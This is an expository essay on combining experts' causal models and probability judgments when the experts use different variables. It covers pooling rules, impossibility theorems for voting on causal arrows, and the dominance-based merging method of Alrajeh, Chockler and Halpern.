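# Aggregating causal models that use different variables

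## Causal models, and variables as ways of dividing up possibilities

Aggregating causal models means combining several people's beliefs about causes and effects into one account that somebody can act on. Combining experts' probabilities is an older, related problem, but a person choosing an action also needs to know what would happen if she intervened. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, describe a policymaker who wants to prevent violence in prisons, or deaths in a famine, and asks several experts for their causal models. The models may well contain different variables, since the experts may be looking at different aspects of the problem. If the data behind the models were available, a statistician could fit a single model to them, but typically the policymaker has only the models, which distil years of experience.

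Two people can use different variables and still have the same beliefs. Suppose two economists study the same married couples. One records each partner's income, and the other records the couple's total income and the gap between them (the first partner's income minus the second's). For a couple earning 30,000 and 20,000, the second economist records a total of 50,000 and a gap of 10,000. Each economist can calculate the other's figures from their own, and they agree about every couple. But they differ on which actions change one variable and leave the rest alone. Giving the first partner a raise of 1,000 changes one of the first economist's variables but both of the second's. To raise the total by 1,000 without changing the gap, each partner would have to get a raise of 500.

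In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, the philosopher Spirtes considers two particles whose positions, P1 and P2, are independent, and redescribes them with the variables C = 2·P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2·P2. If P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both variables, taking C to 3 and D to 6. The new variables are also correlated. If each position has variance 1, C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. Spirtes accepts the intuition that the positions are the right variables because the particles are in separate places and a person can push one without touching the other. But he points out that this intuition doesn't help with IQ and personality, or with GDP and inflation, which do not occupy separate regions of space.

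*Green and grue causal variables* extends his result to linear structural equation models in general, and takes it to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and defends criteria for choosing. The two positions are compatible, since a choice can be better for a purpose without being the only correct one. Either way, competent people can use different variables without any of them being mistaken.

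*Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into one another. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a partial answer. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them using different unobserved variables. The paper states necessary and sufficient conditions under which Alice can guarantee that her unobserved variable is a function of Bob's. One of these conditions is that her variable accounts for all of the dependence between the observables. If the conditions fail, Alice can't guarantee this, even though she and Bob make the same predictions.

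### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables and a set of *structural equations*. Factors outside the model fix the values of its *exogenous* variables. Each *endogenous* variable has one structural equation, which gives its value as a function of the other variables. The model also lists the values that each variable can take. This list is easy to overlook, but it matters a good deal when two people's models are combined.

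Here is a model of a lawn in two lines, with every variable either 0 or 1:

- S = U₁ (the sprinkler runs when its timer is on)
- W = max(S, U₂) (the grass is wet if the sprinkler runs or it rains)

The timer U₁ and the rain U₂ are exogenous; S and W are endogenous. A *context* is a setting of all the exogenous variables. In the context where the timer is on and there is no rain, S = 1 and so W = 1.

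An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual causes. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the dry context above, do(S = 0) turns the first line into S = 0, and the second line then gives W = 0. The equations work in only one direction. Drying the grass with a towel carries out do(W = 0) but leaves the sprinkler running. Similarly, Alrajeh and colleagues note that the equation X = U + Y does not imply that changing X would change Y to X − U.

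Intervening also differs from observing. If a gardener switches the sprinkler's timer off on rainy days, a neighbour who sees the sprinkler idle has evidence of rain, but he would get no such evidence by turning it off himself.

The *causal graph* of a model has a node for each variable, and an arrow from X to Y whenever there is some setting of all the other variables in which changing X changes Y. In an acyclic graph, one with no loops, a context determines the value of every variable, and we can compute these values by starting from the exogenous variables and following the arrows. The graph contains less information than the equations. If we replace max with min in the second line, so that the grass gets wet only when the sprinkler runs and it rains, the graph stays the same, even if each arrow has a plus sign to mark a positive effect. Many authors still treat the graph, with or without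 signs, as the whole model. Alrajeh and colleagues use full equations and accept that the additional information makes merging harder.

To add chance to a causal model, we assign probabilities to its contexts. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) calls the result a probabilistic causal model. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, the probability of wet grass under do(S = 0) is 0.3.

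### Variables as partitions

In ordinary speech, phrases such as "how much I weigh" and "whether I catch the bus" stand for variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall that a variable is a family of propositions about the state of a particular system at a particular time, no two of which can be true together. According to McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, a variable's values must be exclusive, so that at most one holds, and exhaustive, so that at least one does.

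A variable takes exactly one value in each possible state of a situation, so it divides up the set of those states. A *partition* of a set divides it into non-empty cells so that every member lies in exactly one cell. Each variable induces a partition of the possible states, with one cell for each value that it takes in at least one of them. Height in inches and height in feet induce the same partition and differ only in how they label the cells.

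A pack of cards illustrates the remaining terms. Suit divides the pack into four cells, and colour divides it into two. One partition is a *refinement* of another if each cell of the first lies inside a cell of the second, and the second is then a *coarsening* of the first. By convention, every partition refines and coarsens itself. Suit refines colour. Equivalently, the coarser variable is a function of the finer one, so anyone who knows a card's suit can work out its colour.

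The *common refinement* of two partitions is the coarsest partition that makes every distinction either of them makes. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one and a cell of the other. For example, if one partition divides playing cards by colour and another divides them by whether they are face cards, the cells of their common refinement are red face cards, red others, black face cards and black others. A person who uses several variables at once also has a single partition, which is the common refinement of the partitions that the variables induce.

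A *common coarsening* of some partitions is a partition whose cells can each be formed by merging cells of any one of the originals. There can be several, and the term here means the finest unless stated otherwise. For suit and colour, it is colour. For colour and face-card status, it is the partition whose only cell is the whole pack, since every red card shares a face-card category with some black card. This one-cell partition is a coarsening of every partition of the pack, so a common coarsening always exists, but it may be useless because it distinguishes no possibilities.

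All of this assumes a single set of states that both people accept. A pack of cards comes with one, but people who want to relate two models of prison violence have to agree on what the possible states are before they can compare how their variables divide them up. Much of the practical difficulty is in reaching that agreement, which the definitions don't cover.

### Ways in which two descriptions fail to match

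Sometimes one model lacks a variable that the other contains. Suppose crowding in a prison raises tension among the prisoners, and tension leads to violence. An expert who records all three variables draws an arrow from crowding to tension and another from tension to violence. A colleague who never recorded tension draws one arrow from crowding to violence. Each graph is correct for its own list of variables. Crowding and violence have the same cells in both models, so neither variable needs to be translated. We still have to determine whether the two models agree about crowding and violence once tension is added to the colleague's model.

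In other cases both models describe the same feature, but one does so more finely. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 people voting on a proposition. The fine model has a variable for each vote and another for the number of votes in favour. The coarse model has the totals for three groups of 33 voters, and a variable for which side won. A proposition that passes with 50 votes and one that passes with 99 fall into the same cell of "who won". The number of votes can therefore be translated into the winner, but not the reverse. Such a translation can also discard too much, so Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing variables X, Y and Z with their sum X + Y + Z if settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. Theories of causal abstraction make this warning precise. They study maps from a fine model to a coarse one that preserve correct answers about interventions.

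Two variables *cross-cut* when neither is a function of the other, so that each draws distinctions the other misses. This is common and often harmless. Age and eye colour cross-cut, for example, and a single model can include both. It becomes a problem when two people use cross-cutting variables as alternative descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one of the two economists records only a couple's total income, and the other records only the gap between the partners' incomes. The first economist treats a couple earning 30,000 and 20,000 the same as a couple earning 45,000 and 5,000, while the second distinguishes them. But the second treats the couple earning 30,000 and 20,000 the same as a couple earning 60,000 and 50,000, whom the first distinguishes. Neither economist can translate their description into the other's terms, and neither description is more detailed.

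Two models can also use the same word for different variables, which can hide any of these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry has an example, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which Susan steals a bike from a shop whose security is so good that any thief is arrested. Whether her stealing the bike caused her arrest depends on the variable. If the variable is *what Susan steals*, with the bike and a canoe as its values, the answer is no, because she would have been arrested for stealing the canoe too. If the variable is *what Susan does to the bike*, with stealing and buying as its values, the answer is yes. Two witnesses could use the same sentence about the same event and give opposite answers because they have different alternatives in mind. "Cholesterol" causes similar confusion if one doctor means the total and another means a single kind. Comparing the variables'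 cells instead of their names shows the difference.

### Ana, Ben and Carla

The best-known small example in this literature also concerns cholesterol. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, that HDL cholesterol prevents it, and that each is either low or high. In their hypothetical figures, the risk of heart disease is 0.4 when both are low, 0.3 when both are high, 0.1 when only HDL is high and 0.8 when only LDL is high. Total cholesterol is "medium" whenever exactly one of them is high. Setting the total to medium may therefore produce a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the doctor does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous, and add that a randomised trial would yield a single number for its effect, with no sign that the number depended on the method.

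In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong discusses the same case and argues that whether a variable is suitable depends on the effect under study. Total cholesterol may be a poor variable for heart disease but a good one for some other outcome. An example must include at least two outcomes to show this.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Two factors, L and H, each take the value 0 or 1. Written in the order LH, their four possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4. There are two binary outcomes, D and E. The table gives their risks under intervention. For example, the figure 0.4 in the row for state 10 is the probability of D under do(L = 1, H = 0).

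Ana, Ben and Carla record D and E in the same way and differ only in how they describe the cause. Ana uses the total, T = L + H. Ben uses the difference, G = L − H. Carla records only whether L exceeds H.

| State (LH) | Ana's T | Ben's G | Carla: does L exceed H? | Risk of D | Risk of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | no | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 1 | −1 | no | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
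| 11 | 2 | 0 | no | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Their partitions of the four states are:

- Ana: {00}, {01, 10}, {11}
- Ben: {01}, {00, 11}, {10}
- Carla: {10}, {00, 01, 11}

Carla's partition coarsens Ben's, because L exceeds H exactly when G = 1. Ben can therefore answer any question put in Carla's terms, but she cannot always answer one put in his. Ana's variable cross-cuts Ben's, because her cell T = 1 contains one state with G = −1 and one with G = 1, while his cell G = 0 contains one state with T = 0 and one with T = 2. Ana's variable also cross-cuts Carla's, because Carla answers yes for one state in T = 1 and no for the other, and her "no" cell includes all three values of T.

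The common refinement of Ana's partition and Ben's consists of the nonempty overlaps between their cells. Ana's {01, 10} shares 01 with Ben's {01} and 10 with Ben's {10}, while Ben's {00, 11} shares 00 with Ana's {00} and 11 with Ana's {11}. The refinement is therefore {00}, {01}, {10}, {11}, so T and G together identify the state completely, just as L and H do. But the two pairs behave differently under intervention. L and H can take any of their four combinations of values, and a person can change either one while holding the other fixed. T and G have three values each, but only four of their nine combinations correspond to a state. For example, no state has T = 2 and G = 1, so nobody could carry out do(T = 2, G = 1).

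## Why pooling rules depend on the choice of variables

A *pooling rule* combines several people's probabilities or causal judgments into one collective set. The usual rules go event by event or arrow by arrow, so everyone needs an opinion about the same ones. Ana and Ben have probabilities for different events. Ana assigns 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the three values of her total T, and Ben assigns 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the three values of his difference G. Someone who averaged the two lists entry by entry would wrongly find perfect agreement, because Ana's 1/2 is the probability that exactly one of L and H equals 1, while Ben's is the probability that L and H are equal. Ana has no probability for G = 1, since she doesn't distinguish state 10 from state 01.

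Most of the literature assumes that all members of a group use the same variables or propositions. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew) defines its rules for people who assign probabilities to the same propositions, and only near the end discusses groups whose members consider overlapping but different sets. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) likewise gives all experts the same set of variables. But even when everyone uses the same variables, adding or removing some can change the collective judgment.

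### Voting on arrows

In the main example of Bradley and colleagues, an aid agency asks experts about the risk of famine in a region. The experts agree that the relevant variables are rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine, but they draw different arrows between them. For instance, one expert thinks that conflict causes famine directly, while another thinks that it does so only by disrupting farming, which reduces yields. The agency wants a rule that combines the experts' acyclic graphs into a single graph.

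The obvious rule is to vote on each arrow. Suppose that three experts agree that rainfall affects yields, and that their other arrows are as follows:

| Expert | Yields → famine | Famine → conflict | Conflict → yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |

Each of these arrows gets two votes out of three, so the majority graph contains a loop from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields, although no expert's graph contains one. Accepting every arrow that has at least one vote produces the same loop. Requiring unanimity avoids the loop, but then only the arrow from rainfall to yields remains.

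Bradley and colleagues show that the trouble extends well beyond majority voting. They propose four conditions on a rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of acyclic graphs that the experts might submit.
- *Acyclicity*: the collective graph is always acyclic.
- *Unbiasedness*: whether the collective graph has an arrow from V to W depends only on what the experts think about that arrow, and the rule favours neither "yes" nor "no".
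- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one expert whose graph always becomes the collective graph.

With three or more variables, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Bradley and colleagues derive this from a general theorem about yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions, which resembles Arrow's theorem on combining preferences, but there is also a short direct argument. Say that a group of experts *wins* on an arrow if the arrow enters the collective graph whenever they assert it and everyone else denies it. Unbiasedness implies that when the experts split into two camps over an arrow, exactly one camp wins on it. Suppose one group wins on A → B and another wins on B → C. Let each group assert its arrow, and let everyone who is not in both groups assert C → A. Nobody asserts all three arrows, so every expert's graph is acyclic. The collective graph contains A → B and B → C, so it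 can't contain C → A. The people asserting C → A therefore don't win on it, so the people in both groups must win on C → A.

Similar steps show that the same groups win on every arrow, and that an empty group never wins. So the overlap of any two winning groups also wins. Suppose the smallest winning group has two or more members, and pick one of them. Either she wins alone, or everyone else wins together, in which case the rest of the smallest group also wins. Both cases give an even smaller winning group, which is impossible. The smallest winning group is therefore a single person, and her opinion determines every arrow.

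Bradley and colleagues consider giving up each condition in turn, and think the best choice depends on the decision at hand and on how the experts disagree. One option is to relax universal domain and use the rule only when the experts' graphs have enough in common. If the experts agree on the order of events and only let earlier variables affect later ones, no voting threshold can produce a loop. Majority voting also works if we can line the experts up from left to right so that, for each arrow, all its supporters stand to one side of its opponents. With an odd number of experts, the majority graph is then the middle expert's graph. Giving up acyclicity would break with the usual view of causation. Giving up non-dictatorship could mean letting one trusted expert draw the graph while everyone contributes to the probabilities.

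Unbiasedness has two parts, and the agency could drop either. It could stop treating "yes" and "no" alike by demanding a large majority for each arrow. With n experts and m variables, it must require more than n(m − 1)/m votes to guarantee that there are no loops. This threshold rises with the number of variables. With 20 experts, an arrow needs 16 votes if there are four variables and 17 if there are five. An arrow with exactly 16 supporters would therefore disappear when somebody added a fifth variable, even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

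The agency could instead let the decision on one arrow depend on opinions about others. One such rule goes through the arrows in a fixed order and rejects any that would complete a loop, but the result depends on the order. Another chooses the acyclic graph with the fewest total disagreements with the experts' graphs. For the three experts in the table, this rule produces a tie, because each expert's own graph has four disagreements. Alrajeh and colleagues find none of these options very satisfactory. They prefer to merge compatible models by deciding which expert's model is authoritative for each variable, and to leave incompatible models unmerged.

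### Direct causes depend on the list of variables

Whether a graph has an arrow from X to Y depends on what happens when we hold all the other variables in the graph fixed. Adding a variable gives us one more thing to hold fixed, which can remove an arrow even if the original graph was correct.

Take the earlier example in which crowding (A) raises tension (B) among prisoners, and tension leads to violence (C). Suppose that each variable is 0 or 1, and that one expert uses all three, with the equations B = A and C = B. Two colleagues use only A and C, with the equation C = A. Substituting the first expert's equation for B into her equation for C gives C = A, so all three agree about what crowding does to violence. But once tension is held fixed, crowding makes no difference, so she draws no arrow from A to C. Her colleagues do draw one. A vote on the arrows over A, B and C looks like this:

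| Arrow | Expert who uses A, B and C | Two colleagues who use A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | yes | no opinion |
| B → C | yes | no opinion |
| A → C | no | yes |

The arrow from A to C passes by two votes to one. If the colleagues' silence counts as abstention, the other two arrows pass as well, and the collective graph has all three. If silence counts as "no", it has only A → C, and tension is unconnected. Either way, the collective graph contains a direct effect denied by the only person who considered tension.

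This would matter to a prison governor considering a programme that keeps tension low however crowded the prison is. According to the expert who included tension, the programme, do(B = 0), prevents violence. In the graph where tension is unconnected, the programme has no effect on violence, and in the graph with all three arrows, crowding could still cause violence when tension is low. If the governor leaves B out of the vote, everyone votes for A → C and the disagreement disappears, but he can no longer use the pooled graph to predict the programme's effect.

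Bradley and colleagues describe a case in which voting loses a causal relation that every expert accepts. Suppose five experts agree that V₁ affects V₂ through an intermediate variable, but each names a different one. Together they propose ten arrows, each with a single vote, so a majority rule returns a graph with no arrows. Bradley and colleagues take this as a reason to let judgments about one arrow depend on judgments about others, but they offer no concrete rule for such cases.

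People could instead vote on whether one variable causes another *directly or indirectly*. Crowding would then count as a cause of violence by three votes to none, whether or not tension is on the list. But the loop in the famine example would remain, since two of the three experts would still vote for each step around it. The governor also couldn't learn from a list of direct and indirect causes whether crowding causes violence only through tension, which he needs to know to judge the programme.

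### Linear and geometric pooling

Probabilities have a longer history of pooling than causal graphs, and Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, survey many of the proposed rules. According to Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, the two most common are linear and geometric pooling (many authors call the latter logarithmic pooling). Each person i gets a weight wᵢ, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For a state s, the pooled probabilities are:

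- Linear: P(s) = w₁P₁(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s)
- Geometric: P(s) = P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ, divided by the sum of the same product over all states

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) defines linear and geometric pooling for probabilities over the cells of a partition. Geometric pooling divides the geometric average for each cell by the sum of these averages, because they usually add up to less than 1. The result of geometric pooling depends on the choice of partition.

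Suppose that two doctors, Lund and Mora, are trying to explain a patient's cough. They agree on a probability of 0.5 for an allergy, but Lund thinks the main alternative is a virus and Mora thinks it is a bacterium. With equal weights, the calculation is:

| | Allergy | Virus | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lund | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mora | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
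| Geometric average | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Geometric pool | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The geometric averages add up to 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives the last row. Now suppose the hospital's form has only two boxes, "allergy" and "infection". Each doctor writes 0.5 in both, and both rules return 0.5 for an allergy. So geometric pooling gives the allergy 0.625 if the form separates viruses from bacteria and 0.5 if it doesn't, although the doctors' opinions are the same. This is because a geometric average falls further below the ordinary average the more the two numbers differ. The two-box form doesn't record the doctors' disagreement about the type of infection. On the three-box form, that disagreement lowers the score of both types, and the rescaling transfers the lost probability to the allergy.

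Linear pooling gives 0.5 on either form. This is an instance of the *marginalisation property*: pooling and then merging states gives the same result as merging states and then pooling. If a rule has this property, adding hail to the list of events doesn't change the collective probability of snow. According to Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), McConway proved in 1981 that the property is equivalent to another condition: the collective probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event. McConway, and independently Aczél and Wagner, also showed that with three or more states, only linear pooling both satisfies this condition and preserves unanimous opinions. Any other rule that preserves unanimous opinions can therefore give results that depend on how finely we divide the states.

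The weights must also be the same for every event. The aid agency may want to give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict, but if it does, its averages may violate the laws of probability.

Some doubt that the marginalisation property is worth having. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors he has never met whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks each of them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question help him judge whom to trust, and the paper concludes that one professor should get all the weight. He would have missed this if he had asked only where Nixon lives. A rule with the marginalisation property makes no use of what such finer answers reveal. This is a good objection to fixing the weights in advance,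 but it doesn't help geometric pooling in the doctors' case, where the disagreement about the type of infection gives no obvious reason to think an allergy more likely.

Geometric pooling has the different advantage of giving the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a test rules out a bacterium. If the doctors update first, Lund's probability for an allergy becomes 0.53 and Mora's 0.91. Pooling these geometrically gives 0.77, and so does updating the geometric pool. The linear pool gives 0.72 if the doctors update first and 0.67 if they pool first. Dietrich and List call a rule *externally Bayesian* if the order makes no difference, and they consider this condition appropriate when everyone has the same information. As Pennock and Wellman report, Genest showed that no non-dictatorial rule can be externally Bayesian, satisfy the marginalisation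 property and preserve unanimous opinions all at once.

Geometric pooling also has some empirical support. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a finding by Satopää and colleagues that it typically outperforms linear pooling on real data, perhaps because low probabilities affect it more. Some statisticians also think these conflicts between conditions matter less than they seem. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley argued, as did Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one person's. This is a fair point when the pool only summarizes opinion, but it is less persuasive when a policymaker will act on the number, because she would have to explain why her choice depended on how many answer boxes the form had.

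### Losing an agreed independence

Linear pooling has its own drawback, which is especially serious for causal models. It can make two variables dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Bradley and colleagues imagine two experts who agree that drought and political instability jointly cause famine, and that drought and instability are independent. Suppose one expert gives each cause a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The probability that both occur is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first expert and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the second. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.5 for drought, 0.5 for instability and 0.41 for both together. If the two causes were independent in the pool, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

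Let d₁ and d₂ be the experts' probabilities for drought, and i₁ and i₂ their probabilities for instability. The pooled probability of both drought and instability exceeds the product of their pooled probabilities by (d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂)/4, which is 0.16 here. Pooling therefore preserves independence only if the experts agree on the probability of drought or on the probability of instability.

The new correlation makes some sense as evidence. If a drought occurs, the pessimistic expert looks more credible, and she also expects instability. In the pool, the probability of instability given a drought is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. But neither expert thinks that preventing a drought would make the region more stable. Both draw an arrow from drought to famine and another from instability to famine, with nothing connecting the two causes. Drought and instability must be independent in this graph, so the pooled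 probabilities don't fit it. To make them fit, the agency would need to add an arrow between drought and instability, or a common cause, that neither expert believes in. It might then pay for irrigation to prevent instability. Pennock and Wellman note that a network that matches a linear pool will generally have an arrow between every pair of variables.

Geometric pooling does keep drought and instability independent in this example, giving each of their four combinations a probability of 0.25. Pennock and Wellman point out that it always preserves independence when there are only two events, but generally fails to do so when a third depends on both. Suppose we add famine, and the experts agree about its risk except when drought and instability coincide, where one puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The geometric pool now gives drought and instability a probability of about 0.44 each and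 about 0.17 together, whereas independence would require about 0.20 together. As in the doctors' case, disagreement about a finer question, here the risk of famine, has changed the pooled probabilities of the coarser events.

Other rules have the same problem. Pennock and Wellman prove that a pooling rule must be dictatorial if it always preserves agreed independence between the listed events, respects unanimity, and calculates each state's score, before rescaling, from people's probabilities for that state alone. Geometric pooling still keeps some agreed structure. For example, if everyone thinks that X is the only cause of both Y and Z, then Y and Z remain independent given X.

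According to Bradley and colleagues, Genest and Wagner take such results to show that preserving independence is not a reasonable requirement. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the independence reflects a shared causal judgment rather than a coincidence of numbers, and they propose pooling in two stages. The experts first settle on a graph by one of the routes above. Then, for each variable separately, they pool the probabilities of its values given the values of its direct causes. This gives drought and instability a probability of 0.5 each, and the probability of both is 0.25, as the graph requires. The agency can also give the climatologist more weight on rainfall. The experts have fewer probabilities to estimate, too. In one graph for the famine example, with two values for each variable, each expert supplies nine instead of fifteen.

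Pennock and Wellman show that the result of this kind of pooling can depend on the direction of an arrow. In their example, two people each have probabilities for two events. Averaging their conditional probabilities with an arrow from the first event to the second gives a probability of 0.3 that both events occur. Reversing the arrow, without changing either person's overall probabilities, gives 0.333. This is a serious problem if the arrow is just a convenient way of storing probabilities, but less serious for Bradley and colleagues, who treat its direction as a causal claim that the experts settle in the first stage.

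The choice of variables causes more trouble in the second stage, where everyone has to give probabilities conditional on the direct causes in the collective graph. The two experts who never considered tension have no probability of violence given tension. Bradley and colleagues discuss a related case, in which an expert has a probability but rejects the graph. She could report what she would expect after observing the supposed causes, after an intervention on them, or if the collective graph were correct. They leave open how to work out the last of these from her own model.

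The pooled result can depend on the choice of variables even when experts agree on the variables and on every arrow. Suppose two experts both think crowding leads to violence only through tension, and that there is no violence without tension. One gives a probability of 0.9 that crowding leads to tension and 0.9 that tension leads to violence. The other gives 0.1 for each. Their probabilities of violence under crowding, do(A = 1), are therefore 0.81 and 0.01. If the governor leaves tension out and averages these, he gets 0.41. If he includes tension and averages each step separately, he gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

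## Merging models that share some of their variables

The prison experts whose votes produced a misleading graph didn't really disagree. One of them included tension (B) as a step from crowding (A) to violence (C). Her equations, B = A and C = B, imply her colleagues' equation, C = A. Alrajeh and colleagues published a method for merging such models in 2018 and extended it in 2020. For each variable that two models share, the policymaker checks whether one model contains at least as much information as the other about that variable's causes. If so, she takes the variable's equation from that model.

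### When one model dominates another

Let C be a variable in both models, M₁ and M₂. The *parents* of C in a model are the variables with an arrow into C, and its *ancestors* are the variables with a path of arrows leading to C. An ancestor of C in M₁ is an *immediate M₂-ancestor* if it also appears in M₂ and some path from it to C in M₁ passes through no other variable of M₂. If M₁ is the model with tension and M₂ the one without, crowding is an immediate M₂-ancestor of violence, because only tension lies between them.

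M₁ *strongly dominates* M₂ with respect to C, written M₁ ⪰_C M₂, if three conditions hold:

- *MI1*: The parents of C in M₂ are exactly the immediate M₂-ancestors of C in M₁.
- *MI2*: Every path in M₁ from an exogenous variable to C goes through one of the parents that C has in M₂.
- *MI3*: Let X be the set of all shared variables except C. For every setting x of X, every value c of C, and all contexts u₁ of M₁ and u₂ of M₂, do(X = x) results in C = c in (M₁, u₁) if and only if it results in C = c in (M₂, u₂).

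Under MI1, M₁ can have extra steps between a shared cause and C, but it cannot add or remove a shared cause. MI2 excludes outside influences on C that bypass the causes listed in M₂. MI3 requires the two models to give the same result for C when someone sets all the other shared variables.

The model with tension meets all three conditions for violence. Crowding is the only parent of violence in the colleagues' model. If the number of new prisoners is the only exogenous variable, it affects violence only through crowding. Setting crowding to 0 or 1 gives violence the same value in both models. The policymaker therefore keeps B = A and C = B, without the direct arrow from crowding to violence that the vote produced.

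MI2 and MI3 are strict. Suppose that a heatwave (U = 1) also raises tension, so that B = max(A, U). A heatwave then causes violence even in an uncrowded prison, which the colleagues' equation rules out. But the colleagues may have worked only in cool places, where U was always 0, and so never seen this happen. Alrajeh et al. handle such cases with a *default setting*, which gives a value to each exogenous variable that appears in only one of the models. They replace MI2 and MI3 with a weaker condition, *MI4*, which requires the models to agree only when these variables have their default values.

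The model with tension still dominates if the default is U = 0, but not if it is U = 1. So the choice of default is a factual claim about the conditions in which the colleagues gained their experience. The policymaker has to ask them what those conditions were, because their model has no variable for the weather.

### What merging preserves

Two models are *fully compatible* if each shared variable has the same possible values in both and, for each shared variable that has an equation in at least one model, one model dominates the other with respect to that variable. The merged model, M₁ ⊕ M₂, contains every variable from either model. A variable that appears in only one model keeps its equation, and a shared variable gets its equation from the model that dominates with respect to it.

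The dominating model can differ from one variable to the next, so each expert can contribute. Suppose the colleagues also know that violence makes guards resign (R), and use the equation R = C. The merged model is then B = A, C = B and R = C. The governor can infer from it that the programme that keeps tension low, do(B = 0), also prevents resignations. He couldn't have learned this from either original model, since one has no variable for resignations and the other has none for tension.

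The main theorem of Alrajeh and colleagues states what happens when fully compatible models are merged:

- If each model dominates the other with respect to C, then C has the same parents and the same equation in both, so it doesn't matter which one the policymaker uses.
- The merged model is acyclic.
- For any two variables in M₁, one is an ancestor of the other in the merged model if and only if it is in M₁. The same holds for M₂.
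- Any statement about the endogenous variables of M₁, including a statement about the effects of intervening on them, is true in the merged model if and only if it is true in M₁, provided that the unshared exogenous variables have their default values. The same holds for M₂.
- The order of merging makes no difference. With three or more models, this also requires each model to be compatible with the merger of the others.

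The merged graph is acyclic because merging preserves ancestry. If the graph contained a cycle, the cycle would include an arrow from some variable X to another variable Y. The equation for Y came from one of the original models, so that model contains both X and Y. X and Y would be ancestors of each other in the merged graph, and therefore also in that original model, which is impossible because the original model is acyclic.

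### Famine, domestic violence and radicalisation

The models of the two famine experts mentioned earlier are incompatible. Both models include conflict and yields. In expert 1's graph, the only path from conflict to famine goes through yields, so conflict is not an immediate ancestor of famine. In expert 2's graph, conflict is a parent of famine and has no effect on yields. MI1 therefore fails in both directions. If an intervention held yields fixed while conflict broke out, famine could change according to expert 2 but not according to expert 1.

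Two models of domestic violence, which Sampson, Winship and Knight presented in a 2013 article on criminology and policy, come closer to meeting the conditions. According to the first expert, arrest policy affects how much domestic violence occurs, and violence makes victims more likely to call the police, which affects whether there is an arrest. The second expert draws an arrow straight from violence to arrest and traces the effect of arrest on repeated violence through formal and informal sanctions. Both models include violence and arrest, but the first has more detail on their causes and the second has more on what follows an arrest. Merging them gives a single chain from arrest policy to repeated violence. Sampson and his co-authors had joined the graphs this way without a formal theory.

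Whether the merger is justified depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the graphs. The experts supplied only plus and minus signs, and the second expert's arrow from violence to arrest has no sign, so we have to assume that MI3 holds. Arrest policy also raises the same difficulty as the heatwave, because a change in policy could change the level of violence while everything the second expert counts as a cause of violence stayed fixed. The merger is still reasonable if she worked somewhere the policy never changed, in which case that policy becomes the default.

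In other cases, neither expert has the fuller account of a shared variable. Alrajeh and colleagues built two models of how prisoners become radicalised, based on Useem and Clayton's study of prisons in Pennsylvania and Texas. In both models, radicalisation depends on order in the prison, the boundary between the prison and radicalising communities outside, and missionary leadership inside. The Pennsylvania model is more detailed on the boundary and on leadership. But it explains order by corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam, while the Texas model uses rapid growth in prisoner numbers, the use of inmates to help keep order, and deprivation. All six factors may matter, but neither expert has studied what happens when they vary together.

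To cover such cases, Alrajeh and colleagues relax MI1 so that the dominating model must account only for those causes of C that appear in both models. Models that meet this weaker condition, together with MI4, are *partially compatible*. Merging them gives a *partial causal model*, in which some equations have no value for some inputs. In the merged prison model, order has six parents. If its equation comes from the Pennsylvania model, it has a value for every combination of corruption, management and roaming, but only while the three Texas factors have their default values. If corruption and prisoner numbers both rise, the equation has no value.

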